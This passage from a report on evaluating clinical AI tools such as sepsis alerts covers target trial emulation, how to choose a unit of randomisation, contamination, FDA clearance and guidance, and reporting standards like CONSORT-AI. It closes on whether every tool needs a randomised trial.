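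The researchers built the method's assumptions into the simulation, so these results show only that it works when those assumptions hold. One assumption is that treating one patient does not affect another's outcome. This may not hold on a busy ward, where a nurse who answers one alert may reach the next patient later. The simulated effects were also far larger than any plausible effect of a sepsis alarm on deaths, and only patients near the threshold contribute much, so the design needs more patients than a randomised trial. The researchers advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to keep updates small and infrequent, to avoid changing the model in response to random noise.

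### Emulating a trial from records

When the tool is already in use everywhere, researchers can write a protocol for the trial they would have liked to run and imitate that trial with existing records. They specify who is eligible, which courses of action they will compare, when follow-up starts and which outcome they will measure. This method, called target trial emulation, prevents some serious timing errors.

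For example, suppose an alert fires for 1,010 patients and a prompt response has no effect. Ten patients die within three hours, before staff have responded to them. Staff respond promptly to half of the other 1,000, and 10% of each half die later. If analysts count everyone without a prompt response as "slow", the slow group has 60 deaths among 510 patients (11.8%), while the prompt group has 50 among 500 (10%). The difference arises only because patients had to survive long enough to get a prompt response. Starting follow-up at three hours, with only the patients who are still alive, removes the difference.

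The TREWS outcome study resembles an emulated trial of answering alerts within three hours. The main weakness of this approach, as the dispute over the study shows, is that even a perfect protocol cannot adjust for suspicions that nobody recorded. The coin-flip experiment by Nemati and colleagues suggests that analysts can check for bias by running their whole method on a simulated alert that cannot help anyone, since any benefit they find must be bias.

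### Randomising patients, clinicians or wards

Randomisation tests the whole chain at once, but investigators have to choose what to randomise. The kidney-injury trial randomised patients, the Kenyan trial randomised clinical officers and SCREEN randomised wards. Randomising patients gives the most information per patient unless the alerts also change care in the control group, which is called contamination. If a share c of the control group gets the same improvement in care as the other group, the trial observes only

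true effect × (1 − c),

and it needs 1 / (1 − c)² times as many patients. With 30% contamination, it needs about twice as many. Randomising wards avoids much of this, but in the invented sepsis trial used earlier to illustrate power, it raised the required number by 49%. Randomising patients would therefore be more efficient there as long as contamination stayed below about 18%.

Randomising clinicians is a compromise that works well when one person handles each case. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a 238-physician trial of two AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. The trial mainly measured efficiency and had no systematic way to assess errors in the notes. Even a randomised trial can miss what matters to patients if it measures the wrong outcome.

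Consent is hard to get for an emergency alert, and a patient cannot easily opt out of software used across a whole ward. Ethics boards therefore often waive consent when they consider the risk minimal, as they did for the kidney-injury alert that may have done harm at two hospitals. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026), a review of models meant to simulate how patients respond to treatment, calls for stopping rules set in advance. These rules are especially important when patients do not know they are in a trial.

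The model may also need to change mid-trial. Freezing it makes the result easy to interpret, but the trial may then test an obsolete version, or an unsafe one if something like the pandemic happens. Investigators can instead test the updating procedure itself by stating beforehand who may change what, recording which version was used for each patient, and treating the result as evidence about the procedure. For a major change, they can randomise again between the old and new versions. Fixes to the clinicians' AI agent are tested in a similar way on a small scale, with controlled experiments that measure their effects.

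### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

For most AI devices, American law does not require evidence that patients do better. A company seeking 510(k) clearance, which TREWS received, can often use stored data to show that its device is equivalent to an existing one. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined 130 AI devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared from 2015 to 2020. For 126 (97%), the only studies at the time of submission were retrospective. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues cite an estimate that over 90% of approved AI tools lack prospective surveillance, the systematic tracking of how they perform in use.

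Recent FDA guidance deals more with changes to a device than with patient outcomes. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks companies to describe their data, report performance in patient subgroups and plan how to monitor the device after sale. Under guidance updated in August 2025, a company can get advance approval for a plan of future changes, including how it will test them, so that it does not need a new clearance for each one. In January 2026, the agency revised its guidance on decision-support software and relaxed its approach to some programs that give a clinician a single recommendation. None of these documents generally requires a randomised trial.

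Reporting standards call for more detail about a study, but they apply only once somebody has decided to do one. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies in live care and recommends reporting how users interacted with the tool, what errors occurred and whether the tool changed during the study. CONSORT-AI (2020) covers randomised trials and recommends reporting the algorithm's version, how its input data were handled, how its output reached clinicians and an analysis of its errors. A companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols. A study can meet all of these standards and still measure only the time to antibiotics, not patient outcomes. FUTURE-AI goes further by recommending that developers evaluate whether a tool improves patient outcomes, but it is voluntary.

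### Does every tool need a trial?

Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues argue that randomised trials are often too costly, slow and rigid for models that hospitals keep updating. If the tool works, waiting for a trial also delays the benefit to patients. Vickers and colleagues give a theoretical reason not to insist on statistical significance. Someone choosing between two bus routes should take the one that has been faster on average, even if the difference could be due to chance. By the same reasoning, a hospital should use the tool with the best expected result.

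The bus argument holds only if the estimates are unbiased. Randomised and non-randomised studies of kidney-injury alerts had different results, which suggests that the estimates are often biased. An untested tool can also do harm too small for a hospital to notice.

A trial can finish before the model it tests is replaced, which weakens the objection that models change too quickly for trials. Epic released ESM v1 in 2018, and many organisations were still using it in 2025. That is much longer than the 21 months SCREEN took, or the roughly four months the Kenyan trial took to enrol its patients.

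The better objection to randomised trials is their cost, which justifies evaluating some tools less strictly than others. For a program that drafts letters, or a minor update to an alarm that has already passed a trial, a silent run and monitoring can reasonably be enough. The case for randomisation is much stronger when a tool changes treatment for many patients or leads doctors to withhold it.

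Even a very large trial may be feasible for a widely sold alarm. Wong and colleagues report that 731 hospitals were using ESM v2 in August 2025. The nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham recorded 5,832 septic encounters in 168 days, or about 1,400 per hospital per year. If the 731 hospitals averaged a third as many, they would together record about 340,000 a year. The hypothetical sepsis trial, with its tiny effect on mortality, needed about 320,000. No single hospital could run that trial, but a vendor and its customers could probably finish it in about a year by switching alerts on in randomly chosen wards.
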